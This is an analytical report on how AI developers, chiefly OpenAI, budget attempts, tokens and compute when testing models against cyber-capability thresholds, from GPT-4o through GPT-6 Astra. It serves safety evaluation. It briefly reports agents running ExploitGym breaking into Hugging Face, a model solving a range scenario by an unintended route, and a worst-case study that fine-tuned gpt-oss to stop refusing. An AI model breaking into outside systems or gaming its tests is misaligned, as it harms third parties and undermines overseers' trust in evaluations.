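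The rewritten policy nevertheless shows that a company can define a threshold partly in terms of money. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. One of its tests for automated research is whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A cyber threshold could also include a cost limit, for example the ability to produce a working exploit for a fully patched browser for less than $1 million in inference.

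### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as making some commitment on elicitation. It does not include xAI in that list, though xAI has a policy. The entry for Anthropic fits the policy the company had before its 2026 rewrite.

In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), Google DeepMind aims to give models suitable scaffolding and other enhancements, so that its tests also reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) focuses more on the attacker. When Meta prepares a model for testing, it tries to account for the tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use. Neither company specifies how many attempts or tokens this requires.

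| Framework | What the test should match | Minimum budget | When testing is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The adversary in the threat model, with top settings and the best scaffolds | None | New frontier models, major new agents, significant changes to existing models |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | The expected efforts of potential adversaries | None | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of later improvements |
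| Anthropic, July 2026 | No elicitation rule and no cyber threshold | None | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis for some much more capable models |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The scaffolding that later systems are likely to have | None | At regular intervals |
| Meta, 2025 | The tools and scaffolding a given attacker might use | None | During development and before release |

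Commitments in this part of the frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on how they manage risk, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation is 17%. A framework that combined the strongest commitments from all the developers would score only 39% in this area, the lowest such figure among the four areas covered. The paper explains that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing frontier AI risks.

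### What industry bodies and laws expect

The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend a budget either, but it advises developers to write down the assumptions in their threat models, including the tools, skills and resources an attack would require. If a developer did this and published the result, it would supply most of the information missing from the table above, and outsiders could compare the attacker's resources with the tester's.

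The Forum also points to two obstacles: developers have no standard way of eliciting cyber capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare, and their frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups such as state hacking teams. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first, but acknowledges that they could do great harm. Microsoft's framework partly addresses them, since its Critical level covers models that help "a well-resourced and expert actor" develop new ways to attack hardened targets.

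The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is more specific. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, such as adjusting test-time compute (also called inference compute). For misuse risks, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. Developers must also give testers enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities. The code doesn't define "enough", and much of this information goes to regulators rather than the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

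US state laws deal mainly with disclosure. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and both laws leave test methods largely to the companies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise those assessments when they release a new model. A developer can do both without stating how many attempts or tokens it allowed. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets no minimum test budget.

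### What a rule-out has to assume

Researchers from AISI and other organisations have set out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, begin with the ways in which a model could cause harm. They derive test tasks from these, define the conditions of the tests, and connect the results back to the overall claim. For a cyber threshold, an argument of this kind needs roughly four premises:

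1. The developer has identified the main ways in which the model could cause severe harm.
2. A model that could cause harm in one of these ways could also complete the corresponding test tasks.
3. The tests bring out at least as much ability as an attacker could.
4. The model failed the tests.

The budget matters most for premise 3, which may be false if an attacker can spend more than the tester did. The developer then has to argue that the extra money would not have helped. It could point to a score that stopped rising well before the limit, or show that the model never got past an early step of the attack. The budget also affects premise 2, because a model might be able to carry out a real attack over several weeks and still fail a test task with a two-hour limit.

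Premise 4 depends on what counts as failure. A developer might require zero successes in a fixed number of attempts, or accept a success rate below some limit. An occasional success could be harmless if an attack needs many steps to work in a row, but it could be enough for an attack that needs only one exploit.

Matching the attacker's budget once would not settle premise 3 either. Suppose a group with $10 million has an even chance of success. A tester who spent $10 million in the same way would see only failures half the time. If each attempt costs $100 and attempts are independent, $10 million buys 100,000 of them. The group's chance of at least one success drops below 50% only if the success rate per attempt is under about 7 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a tester who saw only failures would need about 430,000 attempts, which would cost $43 million,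 more than four times the group's budget.

No developer is likely to do this for every task, so developers need to understand why a model fails as well as how often. Fifty failures may be quite convincing evidence that a model can't do a task if experts can see that it misunderstands the target in the same way each time, but they should worry the developer if the model comes within one step of a working exploit in several of them.

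### Noam Brown's criticism

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that safety frameworks ignore inference budgets. He says typical tests cost less than $100 per task, while a state could spend $10 million. He wants developers to publish curves showing how performance changes with spending, instead of single scores. For budgets too large to test, he wants projections with stated uncertainty.

His figure for typical tests fits the AISI and Irregular runs, which cost at most about $100 each. Going from $100 to $10 million takes almost 17 doublings. If a model scores 5% at $100 and gains 5.4 percentage points per doubling, as in AISI's illustration, it would reach about 95% at $10 million. If it gains a tenth as much per doubling, it would reach only 14%. A single score of 5% is compatible with both, so a developer that reports only that score doesn't show how much a well-funded attacker could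 gain by spending more.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the gap for any one task. A state's $10 million might have to cover a whole operation, including staff, infrastructure and several separate exploits, whereas a test task is often a single puzzle or vulnerability. If the money were spread over 100 such tasks, each would get $100,000, which is still 1,000 times the typical test budget.

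As Brown says, none of the frameworks in the table sets a budget or requires a curve, but some do address the attacker's resources. OpenAI promises to match the attacker's resources, Anthropic required something similar until 2026, and the EU code names inference compute. Under OpenAI's wording, a tester with a state attacker in mind could not stop at $100 without a good argument that more money would not help. But OpenAI does not publish the attacker's budget, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular test kept the promise.

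#### Cost, uncertainty and rules that age

Cost is a good argument against testing every task at a state's budget. At $10 million per task, 100 tasks would cost $1 billion for each new model. Brown's curves do not require this, because a tester can draw a whole curve from one set of long runs, as AISI did. A developer could also reserve very large runs for the few tasks that most resemble the threshold. Given the scale of harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, a few runs at $1 million each do not seem out of proportion.

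Projections are harder to defend. If a developer measures scores at budgets between $10 and $100 and extends the line to $10 million, it projects across five tenfold increases after observing only one. Even if the trend stays straight, an error of 3 points per tenfold increase in the measured slope grows to 15 points at $10 million. The trend may also bend, since scores on some tasks level off and others stay at zero until the budget is large enough to finish the work. A projection that accounts for this uncertainty might range from well below an indicative threshold to well above it.

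Even so, a very uncertain projection could affect a decision. OpenAI has already treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. If it applied the same approach to projections, a range that included the threshold would be a reason for stronger safeguards. But at $10 million per task, the range could include the threshold for almost every new model, and the threshold would then no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. A developer would have to decide which attackers it is trying to stop and how large a chance of error it can accept, and the published frameworks mostly leave both decisions open.

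Anthropic's experience suggests another objection: numbers in a policy soon go out of date. Token limits that seemed generous for 2024 models would cut many of today's attempts short. This is a good reason not to write a fixed minimum into a framework, but it counts much less against publishing each test's budget with its result, because a developer can update that figure with every model.

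## How many attempts and steps did OpenAI allow when judging its High threshold?

OpenAI gave models 10 to 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle in 2024. From August 2025 it ran each puzzle 16 times and reported pass@12. It was stricter on CVE-Bench, where it reported the average success rate of a single attempt, and more lenient on its cyber range, where one success in 16 trials eventually counted as a pass. It published step limits in 2024 but rarely for later models. OpenAI judged every model below High until February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule out that level.

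### The 2024 tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag challenges, with 10 attempts per challenge and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. Some attempts failed because the model printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cyber risk Low, which was below both Medium and High in the framework then in force.

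For o1-preview, its first reasoning model, OpenAI raised the limits to 12 attempts and 60 rounds. In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* reported that a near-final version scored 26.7%, 0% and 2.5% at the three levels, and the final version scored 43%, 0% and 7.3%. In December, the *o1 System Card* (2024) reported scores of 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview under the same limits. OpenAI attributed the change to an updated evaluation method and called the differences slight, but the professional score had more than doubled. It rated both o1-preview and the full o1 Low.

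METR also tested o1-preview on autonomous tasks, not specifically hacking, and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had improved its performance substantially, and METR expected more inference compute to improve it further. OpenAI described its own December results as a lower bound that longer attempts might exceed.

### Settings from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3-Codex

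OpenAI publishes its test settings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table draws on the cards for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The CTF scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

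| Model | Test | Attempts and scoring | Step or token limit | Reasoning effort | Score | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | CTFs, professional | pass@10 | 30 rounds | Not applicable | 1% | Low |
| o1, December 2024 | CTFs, professional | pass@12 | 60 rounds | Not given | 13% | Low |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | CTFs | 16 runs, pass@12 | Not given | Not given | 27% | Below High |
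| | Cyber range | 30 runs, pass@12 | Not given | Not given | None of 5 scenarios | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | CTFs, professional | 16 runs, pass@12 | 10 context windows | Not given | 76% | Below High |
| | CVE-Bench | pass@1 | 10 context windows | Not given | Well above earlier models | |
| | Cyber range | One success in 16 | 10 context windows | Not given | 6 of 8 scenarios, 1 partial | |
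| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | CTFs, professional | 16 runs, pass@12 | Not given | Not given | Highest up to then | Below High |
| | CVE-Bench | pass@1 over 3 runs | Not given | Not given | 87% | |
| | Cyber range | One success in 16 | Not given | Not given | 8 of 11 scenarios | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | CTFs, professional | 16 runs, pass@12 | Not given | Not given | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | Treated as High |
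| | CVE-Bench | pass@1 over 3 runs | Not given | Not given | 90% | |
| | Cyber range | One success in 16 | Not given | Not given | 12 of 15 scenarios | |

The GPT-5 row is for gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in that release. OpenAI ran its tests at a higher verbosity than customers could select, but verbosity controls how much a model writes and is separate from reasoning effort. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI specified extra-high effort on PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate AI research, but gave no effort setting for its own cyber tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those tests met the framework's commitment to use the most capable settings.

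### Longer attempts made a large difference

On the 2025 range, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios without hints, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them in two of its 30 trials. With hints, the smaller model was also the first to solve a harder scenario set in an online shop. OpenAI thought the larger model probably did worse because it typically ended its attempts sooner. If so, the gap did not come from a limit on steps, and raising such a limit would not have closed it.

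GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could work for longer because it used context compaction. OpenAI allowed it up to 10 context windows and named its improved ability to handle long tasks as one of the main reasons for its higher cyber scores. Irregular had the scaffold needed for compaction but too little time to experiment with it, so its tests didn't make full use of compaction. It found the model no better than GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one.

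The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this evidence and recommended that OpenAI not classify GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High. It also recommended harder tests and continued work to make sure outside testers could bring out a model's full ability.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, allowed 50 turns per challenge when it tested GPT-5. It allowed 1,000 turns for GPT-5.2-Codex, which it ran at extra-high reasoning effort. The average success rate on vulnerability challenges was 35% for GPT-5 and 80% for GPT-5.2-Codex, although Irregular left the easy challenges out of the later test. The published figures don't separate the effect of the better model from that of the larger budget.

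The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after 50 million or more tokens and tens of hours of analysis. CAISI's work included searching real software for unknown bugs, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of High than solving a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is.

### Why CVE-Bench counts single attempts

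OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Since November 2025 it has used professional CTFs to test the first skill, its cyber range for the second and CVE-Bench for the third.

Pass@12 suits the CTFs because they test whether a model can find a difficult solution at all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that real attackers could ask a model to retry an exploit until it works. But OpenAI's exact scoring method is unclear. OpenAI runs each task 16 times and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". Under the standard formula, one success in 16 runs gives a pass@12 of 75%. If OpenAI instead picks the best 12 runs, the same result would count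 as 100%.

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure how reliably a model finds vulnerabilities that the company's experts consider relatively straightforward. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it ran each of 34 challenges three times and reported the average success rate. OpenAI said it measures consistency because it shows how much a model's results cost, and because an attacker who needs many attempts is more likely to trigger systems that detect repeated attempts.

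The choice can change the score considerably. GPT-5.2-Codex's pass@1 of 87% could correspond to a pass@3 anywhere from 87% to 99.8%, depending on how its successes were spread across the challenges.

### Which attackers can afford to fail?

The cost argument is weak for most serious attackers. Irregular reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had an 80% success rate on vulnerability challenges at an average cost of $5.90 per success, or about $4.70 per attempt. If the model succeeded only once in ten attempts at the same cost per attempt, each success would still cost only about $47.

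The detection argument is stronger, but it depends on where the attacker is working. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, then:

chance of getting in = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Success rate per attempt | Defenders catch no failures | They catch 10% | They catch 50% |
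|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% |

An unreliable model is therefore a serious handicap for someone attacking a well-monitored network, but much less of one for someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for bugs, because nobody is watching. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI similarly think hundreds of attempts may be feasible for well-resourced attackers working in private, but would probably deter those trying to stay hidden on live systems.

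In OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, the model has to probe a web application remotely, as it would when attacking somebody else's server. But the benchmark's applications are free and open-source, so a patient attacker could install a copy, make the failed attempts there, and use only the working exploit on the real target.

A criminal group that doesn't care which companies it breaks into can also tolerate failure. With a 10% success rate against 5,000 companies, it would get into about 500, provided the first victims' alarms didn't warn the rest. A spy agency targeting one particular company can't spread its failures across thousands of companies, although it may have the money to build a replica of the network and rehearse.

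OpenAI's argument for consistency applies best to attacks with many steps that the attacker can't rehearse. If a model has an 87% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete ten steps in a row 25% of the time. The High threshold is also about removing bottlenecks to scaling, and a model that needs a person to notice its mistakes and restart it still has a human bottleneck. So pass@1 is a reasonable measure of whether a model can run many operations unattended, but a poor one of whether a determined group could use the model to find and exploit a serious vulnerability.

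### One success in sixteen on the cyber range

For GPT-5, OpenAI ran 30 trials of each cyber range scenario and reported pass@12. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, it ran 16 trials and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. The combined score is the share of scenarios passed.

The number of trials had already changed one result. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that can operate a computer, failed one privilege-escalation scenario in all 16 of its trials in July 2025. When OpenAI ran 30 trials in August, the model succeeded once. If its true success rate were one in 30, all 16 trials would fail 58% of the time.

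Pass-or-fail scoring is generous to the model, which suits a test meant to rule out a capability, but a model that succeeds once in 16 trials gets the same result as one that succeeds every time. The score can also change by chance. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex both passed two scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, one involving a flawed web server and the other a financial company. GPT-5.2-Codex may have been worse at them, but a model with a 4% chance of success per trial would also fail a 16-trial scenario about half the time. OpenAI's published pass-or-fail results don't show which explanation is right.

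Changes to the range also make scores hard to compare across releases. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios in December, or 73%. By February OpenAI had added four harder scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, so its score fell to 53%. OpenAI had also patched one older scenario after GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by an unintended route.

### From three tests to one decision

OpenAI required a model to excel on all three tests to be considered High, and even that was not sufficient. This seems stricter than the definition of High, which a model can meet by automating either whole operations or vulnerability work. OpenAI required all three tests because it had found the skills they measure in past incidents of both kinds.

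The rule also limits the effect of extra attempts. They can raise a model's CTF and range scores, but not its expected pass@1 on CVE-Bench. A model that falls short on CVE-Bench stays below High however often it succeeds on the other two evaluations. OpenAI based the rule on past attacks, which is a weakness because an attacker with a cheap model might make up for poor consistency with many private attempts that human hacking teams could not afford.

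In December 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership reviewed the three tests and other evidence and concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it lacked the required consistency. OpenAI called it the most cyber-capable model it had deployed and expected a model to cross the threshold soon.

Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", the test results above which OpenAI no longer rules out High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but activated the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

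Peak CTF performance had not changed. The CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%, a difference of about three successes over 102 runs, which could easily be due to chance. If OpenAI used the same CVE-Bench threshold for both models, it must have been between those scores. The gain on the cyber range was much clearer, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. GPT-5.3-Codex reverse-engineered a program and used what it learned to break into a server, which earlier models had managed only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

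Irregular's tests did not show a similar jump. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of network attack runs, 72% of vulnerability runs and 53% of evasion runs. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular used a different scaffold for it. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI could have cited these results to justify keeping the model below High, but it followed its canary thresholds instead. A developer should do so if it sets such thresholds in advance and means them to be precautionary.

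### Versions that use more compute

OpenAI sells "pro" versions of some models, which run the same underlying model with more computation. For GPT-5, the extra computation ran in parallel. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology because parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and the standard model was already close to the High threshold for biology. OpenAI's cyber results cover gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not gpt-5-thinking-pro.

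OpenAI had some reason to treat biology and cyber differently, since gpt-5-thinking had solved none of the cyber range scenarios without hints and was far from High. But OpenAI had already decided to treat GPT-5 as High for biology, with or without parallel computation, so a better pro score there could not have moved the model over that threshold. In cyber, where the model was below High, a pro test would have shown how far below it was.

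Critics had already objected in 2025 when OpenAI released o3-pro without new safety results. The blogger thezvi had made a similar complaint about o1 in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, writing that much of the testing in the card was not of the o1 model OpenAI released. He also raised the case of o1 pro.

For GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI said it generally treated the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for the pro version, and tested pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This approach is sensible if staff can tell in advance where extra computation will matter, but it is riskier just below a threshold, where a small increase could change the determination.

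### The gpt-oss worst-case study

OpenAI's most thorough attempt to simulate an attacker in this period used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released in August 2025. OpenAI can't withdraw published weights, so before the release Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This budget is more specific than what the Preparedness Framework gives, but the attacker would spend it mainly on training rather than on attempts.

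The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, on 264 CTFs and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used the highest reasoning setting throughout and scored the professional CTFs by pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

The training improved performance only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed OpenAI's o3. On the cyber range, no model solved any scenario without hints. Many failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI also tried training the model on another model's successful attempts and letting it choose the best of several possible next actions. Neither added more than four percentage points.

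To find out what more attempts could do, the researchers fitted a curve to the pass@k results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate per attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, attempts are independent and this is the usual formula. A lower α means each extra attempt helps less. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. They call the method naive, and it assumes that the model could solve every task given enough attempts.

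At $5 per attempt, 367 attempts would cost about $1,800 per task, well within the budget of the attacker in the study. A pass@12 score therefore understates how well that attacker could do on CTFs with the model. But a high CTF score would not have qualified gpt-oss as High under OpenAI's approach. The model's failure on every unaided range scenario was better evidence that it could not automate a whole attack.

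METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and tested stronger scaffolds as a result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in cyber or biology even after this fine-tuning. The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.

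## Why was GPT-5.6 Sol placed below Critical and GPT-6 Astra at it?

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in July 2026 because Sol could find flaws in hardened software but could not turn them into a complete exploit. GPT-6 Astra did both, against a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI placed it at Critical less than two months later. The two decisions relied on different tests, and OpenAI's system cards report no results for Sol under Astra's test conditions. On the tests both models took, Astra did much better and often used fewer tokens, so the model itself accounts for much of the difference. Nobody has shown whether Sol would have reached Critical with a much larger budget.

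### Sol's results on VulnLMP

VulnLMP, the multi-day search for exploitable bugs in real software, was OpenAI's main test for ruling out Critical in Sol. OpenAI gave the model the programs' source code and a large amount of inference compute. A separate verifier checked what Sol found, because many bugs can crash a program without giving an attacker any control over it.

Sol found credible flaws in hardened targets, and in its best runs it built parts of exploits. It gained some control over one program that GPT-5.5 had only crashed. But it never produced a complete exploit, or anything else that the verifier confirmed as a Critical-level result. OpenAI counted this as evidence that Sol was at High rather than Critical.

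OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) reports that Sol produced no complete exploit "under the conditions tested" in evaluations involving the browsers Chromium and Firefox. In the July system card, OpenAI limited the finding to exploits of critical severity and to software "in standard configurations". The limit to standard configurations is sensible, since an exploit that works only after someone has switched off a program's usual protections is little use against most targets. But it leaves open whether Sol succeeded against any weakened versions.

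OpenAI also ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on the basis of Sol's failure, since these two smaller models did worse than Sol on tests such as CTFs. But for the same money, an attacker could buy twice as many tokens from Terra as from Sol, or five times as many from Luna. OpenAI's reasoning holds only if the extra tokens would not make up for the weaker model.

### Could more compute have replaced judgement?

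OpenAI thought Sol failed mainly because of poor judgement, not because it searched too narrowly. Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved a long investigation, turning crashes into something an attacker could control, and dismissing bugs that had no security value. If OpenAI is right, running more searches in parallel would not have helped much.

Money can replace some kinds of judgement, though. Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 leads, only one of which can become a complete exploit, and investigating each lead thoroughly costs $1,000. A model with good judgement might investigate the ten most promising leads for $10,000. A model that can't tell which leads are promising would have to investigate all 1,000 for $1 million, which a state could easily afford. But spending more helps only if the model can finish the exploit once it has the right lead, and OpenAI's account suggests that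 Sol struggled with that too.

A curve of VulnLMP results against compute would have helped distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI published such curves for ExploitGym, where Sol, Terra and Luna all improved as their reasoning effort rose. For VulnLMP, it published only a written description and did not say how many tokens or dollars it spent, so "high test-time-compute" could mean thousands of dollars or millions.

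### Astra's expert-led runs

After expert assessments and only a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical in Astra. It then gathered evidence for more than three weeks before concluding that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of that evidence, which came from long runs against real software. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and in the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra had the source code, common research tools and web access. It worked in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at Ultra reasoning effort and with up to 64 subagents to take on parts of the work. OpenAI's security experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

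Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

A shorter time limit would have removed part of this evidence. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 36 hours, Astra would not have succeeded against the standard version, and its earlier exploit would not have counted under the condition OpenAI applied to Sol. Astra might have finished sooner if it had started with the right build. The operating-system result would have been the same even with a 12-hour limit.

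The browser test lasted 41 hours, but its total budget was much larger because up to 64 subagents worked in parallel. If all 64 had worked the whole time, the test would have used more than 2,600 agent-hours. The real figure was probably lower, since OpenAI gives only the maximum number of subagents.

The threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems, and two targets are not obviously many. But OpenAI based its determination on all the evidence together, including results from its automated tests and from Irregular. A strict reader could also object that a person, not Astra, noticed the problem with the browser build, though nobody told Astra how to overcome the missing protections. The browser and operating-system exploits were the kind of result that Sol had failed to produce.

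### Did Sol ever have the same set-up?

OpenAI does not report running Sol in the set-up it used for Astra. It could have run Sol that way, because it had introduced subagents and the Ultra setting with Sol in June. It also replaced VulnLMP with other automated tests and the expert-led runs before publishing Astra's results, so there is no Astra VulnLMP score to compare with Sol's.

| | Sol on VulnLMP | Astra in the expert-led runs |
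|---|---|---|
| Targets | Several hardened programs, including browsers | One browser and one operating-system kernel |
| Scaffold | A research harness for many parallel investigations | The standard Codex harness, with up to 64 subagents |
| Reasoning effort | Not given | Ultra |
| Time | Several days | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system |
| Tokens and cost | Not given | Not given |
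| Steering | Campaigns "supervised and redirected over time" | No ideas or direction from the experts |
| Best result | Parts of exploits | Working exploits for both targets |

Lack of time does not seem to explain Sol's failure, since its campaigns also lasted for days. Sol may have had more guidance than Astra, although OpenAI does not say whether people or software redirected its campaigns. Total compute is harder to compare because OpenAI does not say how many lines of investigation Sol pursued at once, and a multi-day campaign with five agents could use far less compute than a 41-hour run with 64.

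The obvious check would be to give Sol the same two targets, time limits and subagents. If Sol succeeded, OpenAI would have been wrong to rule out Critical in July. Repeated failures of the same kind would support OpenAI's view that the problem was judgement.

### Changes to the automated tests

OpenAI changed several of its automated tests between July and September, so some scores in the two system cards are not directly comparable.

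| Test | Sol's card, July | Astra's card, September |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Limits of two and six hours | A token limit and no time limit |
| ExploitBench | Credit for each marker reached in any of five attempts | The same, with full credit if any attempt runs unauthorized code |
| SEC-Bench Pro | The benchmark's public grader | A stricter check on what caused each crash |
| SRE-Bench | Not used | pass@1 and pass@4 |

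The change to ExploitGym matters most for attempt budgets. Under a time limit, a model can do more if the developer's computers generate text faster, and a token limit removes this difference. In June, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an internal service that was faster than the one it sold to the public, so the models could do more in two hours than they could have done for most customers. In that time, a model could generate 5.4 million tokens at 750 tokens per second, the top speed OpenAI announced for Sol on specialised chips, but only 540,000 at 75 tokens per second.

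OpenAI also moved to an offline version of ExploitGym after agents running the benchmark broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Removing the time limit could raise scores and removing internet access could lower them, so an increase from one card to the next would not reflect the model's progress alone. These changes did not affect Sol's classification, because OpenAI treated ExploitGym as informational in July and set no threshold for it.

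On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools a model's five attempts at each flaw, so the model gets credit for each of the 16 markers of progress that any attempt reaches. The September scoring also gives full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends with the model running its own code, which raises scores slightly. A perfect score therefore shows that Astra could exploit every flaw within five attempts, but not that it would succeed on every attempt.

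OpenAI found that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so a larger budget could not raise its score. OpenAI suspects that recalling known vulnerabilities helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, all disclosed after Astra's training data ends, Astra ran unauthorized code much more often than Sol while using far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

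SEC-Bench Pro tests whether models can find 183 known flaws in browser JavaScript engines. OpenAI decided that the public grader could not reliably tell whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, which capped scores, so it added a second AI agent to check each solution more closely. A model could therefore score differently in September without getting better at finding flaws.

### What shared tests say about the model and the budget

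SRE-Bench is the clearest direct comparison of the two models. It tests whether a model can work out how 262 compiled programs behave without seeing their source code. The programs all come from private software, so memorised answers are unlikely. Both models had four attempts per program. Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens in total. A smaller budget therefore cannot explain Sol's lower score.

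More attempts might still have closed the gap. The most favourable assumption for Sol is that it has the same chance of solving every program. Its pass@4 would then correspond to a success rate of about 25% per attempt, and it would need 17 attempts to match Astra's result with four. Since Sol also uses about four times as many tokens per attempt, it would use roughly 17 times as many tokens as Astra in total. If Sol cannot solve some of the programs, no number of attempts would be enough.

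Sandbox Bench, a new internal OpenAI test, has 22 targets inspired by software the company uses, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra broke into ten targets and Sol into one. OpenAI does not report the number of attempts or the token limit, so this comparison is weaker evidence of how the budget affected the result.

#### Sol's two FrontierCyber scores

In September, Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on real software and devices. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. In July, Irregular had reported that Sol solved only 19 of 197.

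| Predicted difficulty | Sol, July | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Irregular does not explain why Sol's score rose, but some of the benchmark's challenges may have become easier. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the benchmark changes as vendors update their software and vulnerabilities become public. A challenge that once required a new discovery can later require only a known exploit. Irregular therefore warns against comparing results from different versions, or even from the same version at different times.

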